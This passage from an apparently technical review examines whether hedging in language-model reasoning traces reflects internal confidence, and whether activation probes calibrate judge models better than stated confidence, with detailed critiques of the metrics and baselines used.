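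The studies that supply these controls used different models, questions and instructions, and most scored the reader against the answer key. A more direct test would give the same reader the same traces under all four conditions and compare its estimates with the model's own confidence, separately for right and wrong answers. Among wrong answers alone, a shared ability to spot errors could not produce a correlation. If the reader's estimates still tracked the model's confidence on those answers, but stopped doing so when the trace came from another question, the trace would be the likely source of the correlation.

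## Do expressions of doubt in a trace match the model's internal confidence?

Podolak and Verma's reader could use anything in the trace, including hedges such as "maybe", "probably" and "I'm not sure". Hedges are the most obvious clue to a model's credence, but they only help if the model tends to write them when it is unsure. Testing this requires measuring both how certain a piece of text sounds and how certain the model was when writing it.

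### Scoring how certain a text sounds

Researchers usually get the first number, decisiveness, from a judge model. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* defines decisiveness as the probability a reader would assign to an assertion after seeing only the response. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had their judge rate each passage's assertiveness from 0 to 1, and gave it rated examples that drew on studies of how people interpret phrases such as "probably". In those examples, a sentence saying that someone was "probably" born in Épinal was rated 0.689, one that put the odds at "about even" was rated 0.506, and "The answer is 100" was rated 1.0.

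On 300 short factual answers, each rewritten to include a hedge, scores from the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a Pearson correlation of 0.884 with people's average ratings of the hedges. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear match. On 759 longer texts, the correlation was 0.629. The short-answer test was fairly easy because the judge's instructions already included ratings for several hedges. Neither test used reasoning traces, so the judge may agree with people more or less closely on those.

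Scores also depend on the judge and its instructions. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on short answers, in which its own set-up gave a correlation of 0.665 but the 2024 paper's gave only 0.210.

Some sentences in a trace fit the scale badly. One rated example, a question about whether the reader is open to changing their view, has a score of 0.011. A step such as "What if x is negative?" would presumably score about as low, although it introduces a new case and doesn't express doubt about any claim. The judge's instructions also assign the maximum score to an answer that declines the question, although declining is usually a sign of ignorance.

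### How people and models interpret hedges

People differ widely over what a hedge means. According to the survey *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), they use and interpret "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. They also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common. A score that reflects the average listener's interpretation is therefore only a rough guide to what a particular writer meant.

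Language models agree fairly well with the average listener about what expressions of probability mean. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn 11 such expressions into percentages. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but mostly gave higher percentages. The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at about 37%.

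Those expressions stood alone, but the reader of a trace has to work out what someone else believes about a particular claim. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly et al., 2024) tested this with 94 people and ten models. In one example, Sonia believes that rain is unlikely today, and the people and models had to judge how likely she thinks it is. For statements an outsider could not check, seven of the models matched the most common human answers better than individual people did on average.

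The models did worse at judging the speaker's confidence when they knew whether the statement was true. For the same wording, the six best models rated the speaker's confidence 7 points lower on average when the statement was false than when it was true. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference. This is the same problem as in the Toyota example, though newer models may have less of this bias. To guard against it, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells its judges to use only the wording and ignore what they know about the subject.

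People respond strongly to hedges. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to exactly the turns where the AI partner was wrong. People's ratings of the AI's confidence fell by 50 points and of its correctness by 17, and they accepted 34% of those turns instead of 59%. When hedges were instead based on an estimate of the AI's uncertainty, some appeared on correct turns and lowered the correctness ratings there too. A hedge that a model writes out of habit would probably mislead people in the same way.

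People find it harder to tell how a doubt affected the rest of the reasoning. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked participants which steps of a trace had influenced later ones. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Someone may therefore notice a doubt without knowing whether it affected the answer.

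### Do reader models reason about the writer's beliefs?

To infer a credence from a hedge, a reader should ask what belief would have led this writer to use those words. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on a related problem, Moore's paradox. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe it", although both halves may be true, because asserting that it is raining implies that the speaker believes it.

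The models mostly recognised that such sentences are odd. They also accepted them far more often when the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, which doesn't imply belief. With reasoning switched on, the worksheet setting raised acceptance by 53 percentage points on average.

The researchers then tested whether these judgements came from reasoning about the speaker. They described 12 situations the speaker might be in, which differed in the facts, her evidence, her beliefs and whether she was making an assertion. Each model rated how likely she was to say the odd sentence in each situation and, separately, how likely she was to have been in each situation, given that she had said it. If the second rating depends on the first, a model should consider only the situations in which it would expect her to say the sentence.

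Most models failed this test. With reasoning on, they accepted 27% to 58% of the situations that their own first ratings had ruled out, depending on the model family, compared with 2% to 34% without reasoning. The traces suggest that the models were often applying a rule they remembered. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their traces.

This is only indirect evidence about hedges, since the paradox is famous and the sentence is strange. Some of the mismatches were also reasonable interpretations. Many involved a speaker who had good evidence for something but could not bring herself to believe it, and some philosophers think she could properly say the sentence. Still, a reader model may also interpret "maybe" by a general rule, which would fail for a writer that hedges more than most.

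### Comparing decisiveness with internal confidence

Most of this research uses the faithful calibration formula described earlier, which comes from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*. That paper averages the result with equal weight on every level of confidence. A model that always sounds certain has a decisiveness of 1 whatever its confidence $c$, so it scores

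$$\int_0^1 \bigl(1 - |1 - c|\bigr)\,dc = \int_0^1 c\,dc = 0.5$$

The 2024 models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 when simply asked to answer, because they almost never hedged. In *MetaFaith*, 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 over ten datasets, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of five prompts for each dataset. Leading models now typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, according to Yona and colleagues.

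These studies used sampling consistency as their estimate of internal confidence. Reasoning traces are harder to compare, because two runs rarely go through the same steps. Gani and colleagues therefore worked step by step:

1. Split the trace into steps wherever there is a blank line.
2. Have the judge score the decisiveness $D$ of each step.
3. Estimate the model's internal confidence $C$ at that step.
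4. Compute the faithfulness of the step, $F = 1 - |D - C|$, and average it over the trace.

They estimated $C$ in three ways. The first starts from the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. It uses the hidden states (the activations in the network's last layer) to select the tokens most closely related to the previous step, then blends the result with the confidence carried over from earlier steps, giving the current step a weight of 40%.

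The second estimate uses only token probabilities. At each position, it averages the negative log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, which gives a high number when one token dominates. The researchers divided this number by 8, which they chose based on preliminary results, and capped it at 1. If five tokens have a probability of 0.2 each, the confidence is 0.20. If one has 0.99 and the other four have 0.0025 each, it is 0.60. These values are not probabilities that a claim is true, so the gap between $D$ and $C$ depends partly on the choice of 8.

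The third estimate is a form of sampling consistency. The researchers kept the prompt and all earlier steps, had the model continue from there ten times, and counted how many continuations a small judge model classified as consistent with the original step. To save computation, they did this for at most 20 steps in each trace.

The study covered seven open-weight models, including QwQ-32B, the full DeepSeek-R1 and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. The five datasets were AIME (competition mathematics), SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), LegalBench (legal reasoning) and MuSR (reasoning about short stories).

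With ordinary prompts, QwQ-32B and the smaller DeepSeek model scored between 0.65 and 0.79 for faithfulness. These scores are higher than the earlier results but on a different scale, because Gani and colleagues averaged only over the range of confidence each model showed, to avoid penalising a model for never being very unsure. Suppose a model's confidence varies evenly between 0.6 and 1 from one trace to the next, and stays constant within each trace. If every step has a decisiveness of 0.8, the model scores 0.9 even though its wording doesn't vary with its confidence. A score of 0.79 is therefore weak evidence that a model's hedges carry information.

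Asking the models to express their uncertainty in the trace barely changed the score, but it sometimes improved their answers. The smaller DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME rose from 62.8% to 77.2% when the prompt described the model as highly aware of its uncertainty.

### When the estimates of internal confidence disagree

Correlations are more informative here because they don't depend on the scale. Averaged over models, tasks and prompts, the rank correlation of a trace's decisiveness was 0.631 with its token-probability confidence but only 0.104 with sampling consistency. The table gives the correlations for single steps, and how often each estimate was higher or lower than decisiveness (the rest were ties).

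| Estimate of internal confidence | Correlation with decisiveness, per step | Confidence higher than decisiveness | Confidence lower than decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.210 | 65.4% | 26.9% |
| Token probabilities | 0.445 | 54.1% | 31.2% |
| Sampling consistency | 0.163 | 46.4% | 44.7% |

The models mostly sounded less confident than estimates from their hidden states suggested, but they understated and overstated their confidence about equally often when it was measured by consistency across samples.

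One possible explanation is that sampling consistency is just a noisy version of the same quantity. But if only a share $\rho$ of the variation in an estimate is real, noise multiplies its correlations by about $\sqrt{\rho}$. To turn 0.631 into 0.104, $\rho$ would have to be

$$\left(\frac{0.104}{0.631}\right)^2 \approx 0.03$$

so 97% of the variation in sampling consistency would have to be noise. It is more likely that the two estimates measure partly different things.

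Token probabilities may correlate with decisiveness partly because both depend on wording. A model can usually continue in more ways after "maybe" than in the middle of an equation, so hesitant wording could lower token probabilities regardless of what the model believes about the answer. The correlation of 0.631 may therefore overstate how well hedges indicate credence.

Sampling consistency has the opposite weakness. All ten continuations start from the same earlier steps, and if those steps lead the model to express the same doubt ten times, the doubtful step counts as fully consistent. In one LegalBench trace, QwQ-32B had to decide whether a sentence about powers of attorney overruled an earlier court decision. It wrote that it was uncertain, reconsidered, and correctly answered no. The trace's decisiveness was 0.565, while its internal confidence was 0.676 by token probabilities, 0.726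 by hidden states and 0.880 by sampling consistency.

At most one of these estimates can equal the model's credence in its answer, and possibly none does. A reader who infers a credence of 0.6 from the trace is therefore nearly right by one estimate and badly wrong by another. If a study reports only one estimate, the same hedges can look fairly faithful or almost uninformative, depending on which estimate it reports.

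Sampling consistency can also depend on how long a model reasons. For a MuSR story about where a pilot would look for a logbook, QwQ-32B wrote three steps and chose the wrong place, with a consistency of 1.000. The smaller DeepSeek model wrote 147 steps and chose correctly, but its consistency was 0.535. QwQ-32B may have been confident in its wrong answer. The DeepSeek model's lower consistency could come from the many intermediate steps it might have written differently, even if it was confident by the end.

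### What reasoning training does to hedging

The clearest evidence that hedges can mislead a reader comes from Gani and colleagues, who compared two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with versions of the same models that other researchers had trained further on mathematics and science traces from DeepSeek-R1. Each cell in the table gives the value for the chat model, then for the version with reasoning training.

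| Model | Test | Decisiveness | Hidden-state confidence | Token-probability confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SuperGPQA | 0.804, 0.463 | 0.841, 0.888 | 0.739, 0.787 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME | 0.793, 0.634 | 0.882, 0.881 | 0.775, 0.842 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SuperGPQA | 0.959, 0.584 | 0.911, 0.925 | 0.909, 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME | 0.974, 0.750 | 0.943, 0.927 | 0.964, 0.874 |

After the training, the Llama model sounded much less sure on SuperGPQA, but the confidence estimated from its hidden states rose slightly. A reader who took the hedges literally would have misjudged this confidence by 0.037 before the training and by 0.425 afterwards, because the hedges then implied much lower confidence.

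The most likely reason is that training a model to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's traces, which contain a lot of hesitation and self-correction, teaches it to write the same way. The median trace length on SuperGPQA also rose from about 800 to 7,300 tokens. Decisiveness is an average over all steps, so a long search with many tentative steps gets a low score even if the model ends up certain.

The model may still have had doubts. Both estimates in the table start from token probabilities, and a model trained on thousands of hesitant traces may assign a high probability to "Wait" as the next word. Its confidence in the wording could then be high even if its credence in the answer was low. Sampling consistency might have given a different result, but the researchers did not report it for these pairs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the token-probability estimate fell by about 0.09 on both tests, so some of its extra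 hedging may reflect lower confidence, though decisiveness fell by much more.

Other training can have the opposite effect. The DeepSeek model built on the same base as Qwen3-8B sounded more certain than Qwen3-8B but had lower token-probability confidence. This brought the two measures closer together, and the DeepSeek model's faithfulness on Humanity's Last Exam was 0.785, compared with 0.546 for Qwen3-8B. A reader would therefore have to interpret the same hedge differently in the two models, even though they have the same size and base.

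Hesitation can also leave a model's stated confidence unchanged. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) compared the confidence of two image-reasoning models just before and just after each sign of hesitation. Qwen3-VL's confidence changed by at most 0.02 in 78.5% of cases, and neither model became systematically less confident. In one trace, the model hesitated six times, gave its confidence as 9 out of 10 and was wrong. A reader therefore can't assume that a model becomes less confident each time it writes "wait", though backtracking may still mark real uncertainty in some traces.

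### Can a reader learn a model's habits?

Hedges in traces do contain information about whether the answer is right. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, counted the hedges $h$ in a trace and the phrases $v$ that signal checking, such as "let me verify", and computed

$$\mathrm{HVR} = \frac{h}{v + 1}$$

A trace with six hedges and two checks has a ratio of 2. Across seven reasoning models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, this ratio had an average AUROC of 0.751, about the same as the models' stated confidence (0.745). Combining the two gave 0.790. Traces with no hedges were correct 96.1% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for all traces.

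Hedges in final answers seem much less useful than hedges in traces. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, and unprompted hedging had an AUROC of only 0.56. The two studies used different questions and models, but a trace does have more room for expressions of doubt that the final answer leaves out.

Hard questions lead to longer searches for an answer, more hedges and more mistakes, so hedges could predict mistakes even if the model were always sure of its final answer.

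Pandey and colleagues also found large differences between models. They had to build a separate list of phrases for each model from 90 of its traces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no hedges in 53.3% of its traces, compared with 0.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For both models, they had only the providers' summaries of the reasoning, which may leave out hedges.

A reader could adapt to such differences if each model used its hedges consistently, for example by writing "perhaps" whenever its confidence is about 90%. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested this on 13 models' answers, not their traces. For each hedge, it averaged the model's sampling consistency over the sentences containing that hedge, then used the average to predict consistency in new sentences. The average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 when the new sentences came from the same task,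 and between 0.12 and 0.29 when they came from a different one.

The small errors on the same task are weak evidence, because the averages for different hedges were close together. For most models, the expressions ranked in a similar order from task to task, but much of this similarity came from sentences with no hedge, which the analysis counted as another kind of expression. For Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation between tasks was 0.88 with those sentences and 0.27 without them. Whether Qwen3-32B hedged at all was therefore much more informative than which hedge it used.

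## Can confidence be read from a model's activations?

Since the same hedge can mean different things in different models, an observer with access to the network might judge confidence better from its activations than from its wording. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) does this for judge models, using a judge's hidden states (its activations while it writes). The training labels record whether the judge's verdict was correct, not what the judge believed.

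A judge's verdicts are mostly right when it believes they are, so a probe trained on verdicts labeled right or wrong could be tracking either correctness or belief. Gulati and Wunder (2026) trained similar probes in *Auditing the Judge* and acknowledge that they cannot tell which their probes learned.

### How the probe works

Companies use judge models to rank other models and to supply rewards in training. Radharapu and colleagues, who work at Meta, wanted to know which verdicts to trust and which to send to a person or a better model. Their judges see a question and two responses and decide which response is better. The method has four steps:

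1. Ask the judge to reason about the two responses, and to express any uncertainty about its verdict in that reasoning.
2. Let it write the reasoning and the verdict.
3. Record the activations at the last token, in one layer near the middle of the network.
4. Multiply each activation by a learned weight, add up the results and a constant, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.

If $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the weights and $b$ the constant, the estimated confidence is

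$$\hat{y} = \min\bigl(1, \max(0,\; w^\top h + b)\bigr)$$

The researchers fit $w$ and $b$ by minimizing the Brier score on 4,000 verdicts. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so $\hat{y}$ estimates the chance that the verdict is right. They trained one probe for each judge and used validation data to pick the layer. Middle layers did best.

Reading one position keeps the method cheap, but it may miss something. Sarfati and colleagues pooled activations from the whole trace of a forecasting model, on the grounds that no single position keeps all the information. Their probes were also much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. (Lin and colleagues' 2022 probe on GPT-3's embeddings was a simple forerunner of these methods, and other researchers use attention probes to follow a belief through the reasoning.)

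The training verdicts came from the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) dataset. Half were from PPE Correctness, which has questions about science, mathematics, coding and following instructions, each with one right response and one wrong one. The other half were from PPE Preference, where a person had chosen between two chatbot replies. There, a verdict counts as correct if it matches the person's choice, so on those examples the probe learned to predict agreement with human preferences.

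The team tested eight models as judges. Six were Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Qwen 32B and a J1 version of each, which had extra training as a judge. The other two, Llama Scout and GPT-OSS-20B, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

### The Kuiper statistic

Radharapu and colleagues report ECE but rely mainly on the Kuiper statistic, which needs no bins. Sort the $n$ verdicts by confidence, from the lowest score $S_1$ to the highest $S_n$, and let $R_j$ be 1 if verdict $j$ was correct and 0 otherwise. Then keep a running total of the differences, each with a weight $W_j$:

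$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(R_j - S_j)\,W_j, \qquad C_0 = 0$$

The statistic is the distance between the highest and lowest points that the total reaches:

$$K = \max(C_0, C_1, \ldots, C_n) - \min(C_0, C_1, \ldots, C_n)$$

If the scores are calibrated, the total fluctuates near zero. If they are too high over some range, the total falls steadily across that range. The statistic measures the size of that fall, so a lower value means better calibration.

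The researchers set $W_j = S_j$, so that mistakes at high confidence count for more. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time. If its confidence is always about 0.95, the ECE is 0.25 and the Kuiper statistic is about $0.95 \times 0.25 = 0.24$. If its confidence is always about 0.45, the ECE is still 0.25, but the Kuiper statistic is only about 0.11. This weighting suits someone who plans to keep only the confident verdicts, but it also favours methods that err towards underconfidence.

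### Calibration against other methods

The researchers compared the probe with three other ways of measuring the judge's confidence. In the first, the judge gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. In the second, called consistency, the researchers sampled ten verdicts and took the share that favored a response. In the third, called majority, they replaced the verdict with the most common of the ten and used its share as the confidence. Each cell below gives the Kuiper statistic, then ECE.

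| Judge | Test | Probe | Stated confidence | Consistency | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | PPE Correctness | 0.017, 0.025 | 0.135, 0.131 | 0.211, 0.208 | 0.215, 0.202 |
| Llama 70B | JudgeBench | 0.062, 0.077 | 0.152, 0.145 | 0.231, 0.243 | 0.238, 0.224 |
| Llama 70B | RewardBench | 0.065, 0.067 | 0.035, 0.045 | 0.039, 0.052 | 0.040, 0.041 |
| J1 Llama 8B | PPE Correctness | 0.047, 0.069 | 0.219, 0.213 | 0.278, 0.260 | 0.279, 0.261 |
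| J1 Llama 8B | JudgeBench | 0.122, 0.135 | 0.274, 0.263 | 0.282, 0.259 | 0.271, 0.259 |
| J1 Llama 8B | RewardBench | 0.166, 0.190 | 0.009, 0.007 | 0.078, 0.078 | 0.076, 0.075 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PPE Correctness | 0.069, 0.119 | 0.146, 0.152 | 0.093, 0.098 | 0.099, 0.103 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | JudgeBench | 0.060, 0.126 | 0.128, 0.127 | 0.076, 0.110 | 0.074, 0.100 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | RewardBench | 0.140, 0.192 | 0.020, 0.019 | 0.017, 0.025 | 0.017, 0.028 |

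On new examples from PPE Correctness, the probe had the lowest Kuiper statistic for all eight judges. On PPE Preference, it had the lowest for six, and majority did slightly better for the two Qwen judges (0.038 against the probe's 0.066 for Qwen 32B).

JudgeBench and RewardBench were not in the training data. JudgeBench has 620 pairs of right and wrong responses on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and the probe again had the lowest Kuiper statistic for every judge. The results for GPT-OSS-20B are less clear. Its probe had a better Kuiper statistic than the alternatives on PPE Correctness and JudgeBench, but both sampling methods had better ECE. The weighting may partly explain this, since it gives less weight to errors at low confidence.

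The probe needs one run of the judge, while consistency and majority need ten, so it uses about a tenth of the compute. Stated confidence also needs only one run. The probe also requires access to the judge's activations and thousands of verdicts with known answers, and it may need replacing if the judge is trained further.

### Why did the probe fail on RewardBench?

On RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs that are mostly chat, stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe for every judge. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to RewardBench being easy, with most of the judges right on 84% to 94% of it. Stated confidence is usually too high, so it looks accurate when most answers are right. The probe reduces overconfidence but ends up too low, which they consider an acceptable tradeoff in fields such as medicine, where a confident mistake is harmful.

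The part about stated confidence is convincing. J1 Llama 8B was right on about 60% of PPE Correctness, 55% of JudgeBench and 84% of RewardBench. If it was overconfident throughout the first two benchmarks, its ECE implies an average stated confidence of about 0.81 on both. On RewardBench the average must have been within 0.01 of 0.84. Its average stated confidence was therefore nearly the same on all three benchmarks, and happened to match its accuracy on RewardBench.

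The part about the probe is weaker, because a simpler explanation predicts the same failure. Squared-error training with a constant term pushes a probe's average output towards the share of correct verdicts in its training data. Its outputs would then be too low on easier tests and too high on harder ones, even without a general bias towards caution.

One can check this against an observer who ignores the activations and always gives the judge's training accuracy. That observer's ECE is just the difference between the training accuracy and the test accuracy. The published accuracies allow a rough calculation, if the five PPE Correctness benchmarks had equal shares in training. (The accuracies come from runs in which the judges also stated a confidence.)

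| Judge | Training accuracy | JudgeBench ECE, constant | JudgeBench ECE, probe | RewardBench ECE, constant | RewardBench ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 57% | 0.020 | 0.119 | 0.174 | 0.145 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 60% | 0.055 | 0.135 | 0.240 | 0.190 |
| Llama 70B | 66% | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.233 | 0.067 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 70% | 0.028 | 0.074 | 0.247 | 0.140 |
| Qwen 32B | 72% | 0.073 | 0.059 | 0.214 | 0.106 |
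| J1 Qwen 32B | 72% | 0.057 | 0.048 | 0.224 | 0.128 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69% | 0.105 | 0.126 | 0.231 | 0.192 |
| Llama Scout | 54% | 0.041 | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0.088 |

JudgeBench is about as hard for most judges as the training data, so the constant does well there, with a lower ECE than the probe for six of the eight judges. The probe's good calibration on JudgeBench is therefore little evidence that it found anything in the activations. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) treats ECE as a secondary measure because an uninformative constant can do well on it.

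On RewardBench, the probe did better than the constant for every judge except Llama Scout, so it had learned more than one number. Afrin and Shihab also prove an inequality that shows roughly how much more. If $\pi$ is the accuracy on a test and $\mu$ the average confidence, then

$$\text{calibration error} \ge |\pi - \mu|$$

and the same holds for ECE. For Llama 70B, an accuracy of 89% and an ECE of 0.067 mean that the probe's average was at least 0.82, well above the training accuracy of 0.66. For J1 Llama 8B, the average was probably about 0.65, up from 0.60, when it should have been 0.84. The Llama 70B figure may flatter the method. In a separate comparison of training losses, a probe for the same judge with the same kind of loss had an ECE of 0.120 on RewardBench.

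PPE's own mathematics questions provide the most useful evidence against the explanation that the probe is simply cautious. Qwen 32B answered 95.6% of them correctly, so they were even easier than RewardBench, yet the probe's ECE was only 0.032. Always giving a confidence of 0.72 would have produced an ECE of about 0.23. The probe can therefore give high confidence on easy material if similar material was in its training data.

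The probe may have learned a typical accuracy for each kind of task. RewardBench's chat examples probably look most like PPE Preference, where the judges agreed with people only 53% to 67% of the time. If the probe applied that accuracy to RewardBench, its confidence would be far too low. One could test this by training a probe on data where the judge is nearly always right about chat, then trying it on harder chat examples. A probe that had learned typical accuracies would be overconfident there, while one that was just cautious would not.

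Results from other probes suggest that the learned level is only part of the problem. Xi and colleagues trained a probe on TriviaQA, where Qwen3-14B was right 73% of the time. On EntityQuestions, another set of short factual questions, the model was right only 27% of the time, but the probe's ECE was 0.014. A probe that always gave 0.73 would have had an ECE of 0.46, so this one clearly adjusted to the change in difficulty.

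On MATH-500, a mathematics test, the same probe had an ECE of 0.398. The model was right 94% of the time, so even the constant would have done better, with an ECE of about 0.21. The probe's AUROC was still 0.864. Activations seem to shift on unfamiliar material, which can raise or lower all the probe's scores together while leaving their order mostly intact.

*Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) also reports that probes trained in English still ranked problems usefully in other languages, but their Brier scores and ECE became much worse. Spreading the same number of training labels across several languages lowered ECE for all eight models.

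### Does the probe rank verdicts better?

AUROC is a better test of whether the probe found a signal, because a probe that gives every answer the same confidence scores 0.5. Radharapu and colleagues report AUROC for JudgeBench in an appendix.

| Judge | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | ECE, probe | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.524 | 0.468 | 0.119 | 0.188 |
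| J1 Llama 8B | 0.554 | 0.535 | 0.135 | 0.263 |
| Llama 70B | 0.581 | 0.580 | 0.077 | 0.145 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.632 | 0.620 | 0.074 | 0.155 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.620 | 0.645 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.691 | 0.689 | 0.048 | 0.113 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.712 | 0.692 | 0.059 | 0.107 |

The probe had the highest AUROC of 11 methods for five of the seven judges, but usually by very little. With 620 examples, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02, so most of the differences between the probe and stated confidence could be due to chance. For GPT-OSS-20B, energy, a score computed from the raw logits, reached an AUROC of 0.715, far higher than the probe's.

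For J1 Qwen 32B, the probe and the stated confidence ranked verdicts equally well, but the probe's ECE was less than half as large, so the probe mainly improved calibration. That helps someone deciding which verdicts to accept, but it doesn't establish that the probe measured the judge's credence. The judge may have been as sure as it said, in which case the probe corrected for its overconfidence.

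The researchers also plotted the accuracy of verdicts above each confidence threshold. At the highest thresholds, the verdicts selected by the probe were more often right than those selected by stated confidence, but there were fewer of them. Any method that gives lower scores would be expected to show some of this difference, because fewer of its verdicts pass a given threshold. A fairer comparison would select the same number of verdicts with each method.

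Gulati and Wunder also compared a confidence score from a model's output with one from its activations. Three open-weight models solved mathematics problems and then judged their own solutions, and a person could review only the 5% of answers with the lowest scores. One score was the probability the model gave to the word "yes" when judging its solution, much like P(True). The other came from a probe trained to predict correctness from 32 attention heads (components that move information between tokens).

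The probe detected more of the errors than the judge's own probability did in all six combinations of model and test, with a median gain of 7.4 percentage points. For Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, the probe detected 48.7% of the errors, against 26.3% for the judge's probability. The probe's AUROC was also higher in five of the six combinations. So a probe can extract more information than the judge's verdict token provides, at least on the kind of problem the probe was trained on.

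The advantage mostly disappeared when they trained the probe on one mathematics dataset and tested it on the other. Its AUROC fell in all six cases, and the judge's own probability did better in five. On the MATH dataset, for example, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.865 when trained on MATH and 0.595 when trained on GSM8K. A predictor trained on GSM8K using seven surface features, such as the solution's length and number of digits, reached 0.771. The two datasets also differed in numerical precision and maximum answer length, so the change of questions may not be the only cause of the drop. Still, the two sets of school and competition mathematics are fairly similar, and Xi and colleagues' probe kept its ranking over a larger change.

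A probe can also rank right answers above wrong ones mostly by detecting hard questions, as Xi and colleagues' probe did. When they compared only right and wrong answers to the same question, its AUROC for Qwen3-14B was 0.650, no better than counting how often the model gave each answer. On every dataset, the same-question AUROC was 0.07 to 0.24 lower than the AUROC over all answers.

Sarfati and colleagues found some evidence that correctness probes respond to information that affects the model's forecasts. They removed an influential news article from a forecasting prompt and measured how much the forecast changed. The change in the probe's activations had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the change in the forecast, compared with 0.22 for the change in the written reasoning. A probe that had learned only the average difficulty of the questions would not show this pattern.

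### How much does the probe gain from hedging?

Radharapu and colleagues instructed the judges in their experiments to express their doubts, hoping this would help the probe. The activations at the last token depend on everything the judge has written, so the probe may partly be picking up the judge's written hedges. If so, it has the same problems as hedges, such as varying between models and between styles of training.

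The paper tests the instruction only on stated confidence. Each cell gives the Kuiper statistic for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Judge | With the instruction to express uncertainty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.143 | 0.203 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.185 | 0.171 |
| Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.178 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.162 | 0.200 |

The instruction helped three of the four judges and slightly hurt J1 Llama 8B. It hurt that judge more on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.262 with the instruction, 0.211 without). Nobody ran the same comparison for the probe, so its gain from hedging is unknown. That gain could be close to zero if the relevant activations form regardless of what the judge writes.

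A probe can be useful without any hedging by the judge. Gulati and Wunder read the activations at the end of the judge's prompt, before the judge had written anything, and got AUROC values between 0.81 and 0.91 on familiar tests. But the solution being judged could itself contain hedges. A direct test would be to delete the hedges from a judge's trace, run the edited text through the judge again and measure how much the probe's score changes.

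### Was stated confidence a fair competitor?

The case for the probe rests largely on its outperforming stated confidence, but a better prompt can improve stated confidence considerably. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) had ten leading closed models decide whether a document supported a claim, and compared a plain request for a confidence score with a prompt that made the model argue both sides and warned it, "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations."

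These results don't show that newer models are better calibrated than older ones. With the plain prompt, the calibration error (a version of ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of predictions) averaged 11.3% for the five older models, such as GPT-4o, and 11.0% for the five newer ones, such as GPT-5.4. With the longer prompt, it averaged 6.7% for the older models and 7.9% for the newer ones. The warning accounted for nearly all of the improvement in both groups. With the longer prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points for the newer models and fell by 1.8 for the older ones.

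This weakens the case against stated confidence somewhat, because Radharapu and colleagues gave their judges no such warning. If the warning lowered Llama 70B's ECE on PPE Correctness by the same roughly four points, the ECE would still be around 0.09, well above the probe's 0.025. But this is a guess, because Hsiao tested the warning on a different model and task. His judges assessed one text at a time. He did not compare them with a probe, which would have needed activations that providers of closed models do not release.

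A warning also shares the probe's weakness of mostly lowering confidence. J1 Llama 8B's stated confidence on RewardBench was almost exactly right on average, so a warning that lowered it would have made it less accurate.

The larger unfairness is that the probe was trained on 4,000 verdicts with known answers, while no labels were used to adjust the stated confidence. Rescaling the stated confidence with the same labels could have brought it in line with the judge's accuracy. This might have closed most of the gap for J1 Qwen 32B, whose stated confidence already ranked verdicts on JudgeBench as well as the probe did.

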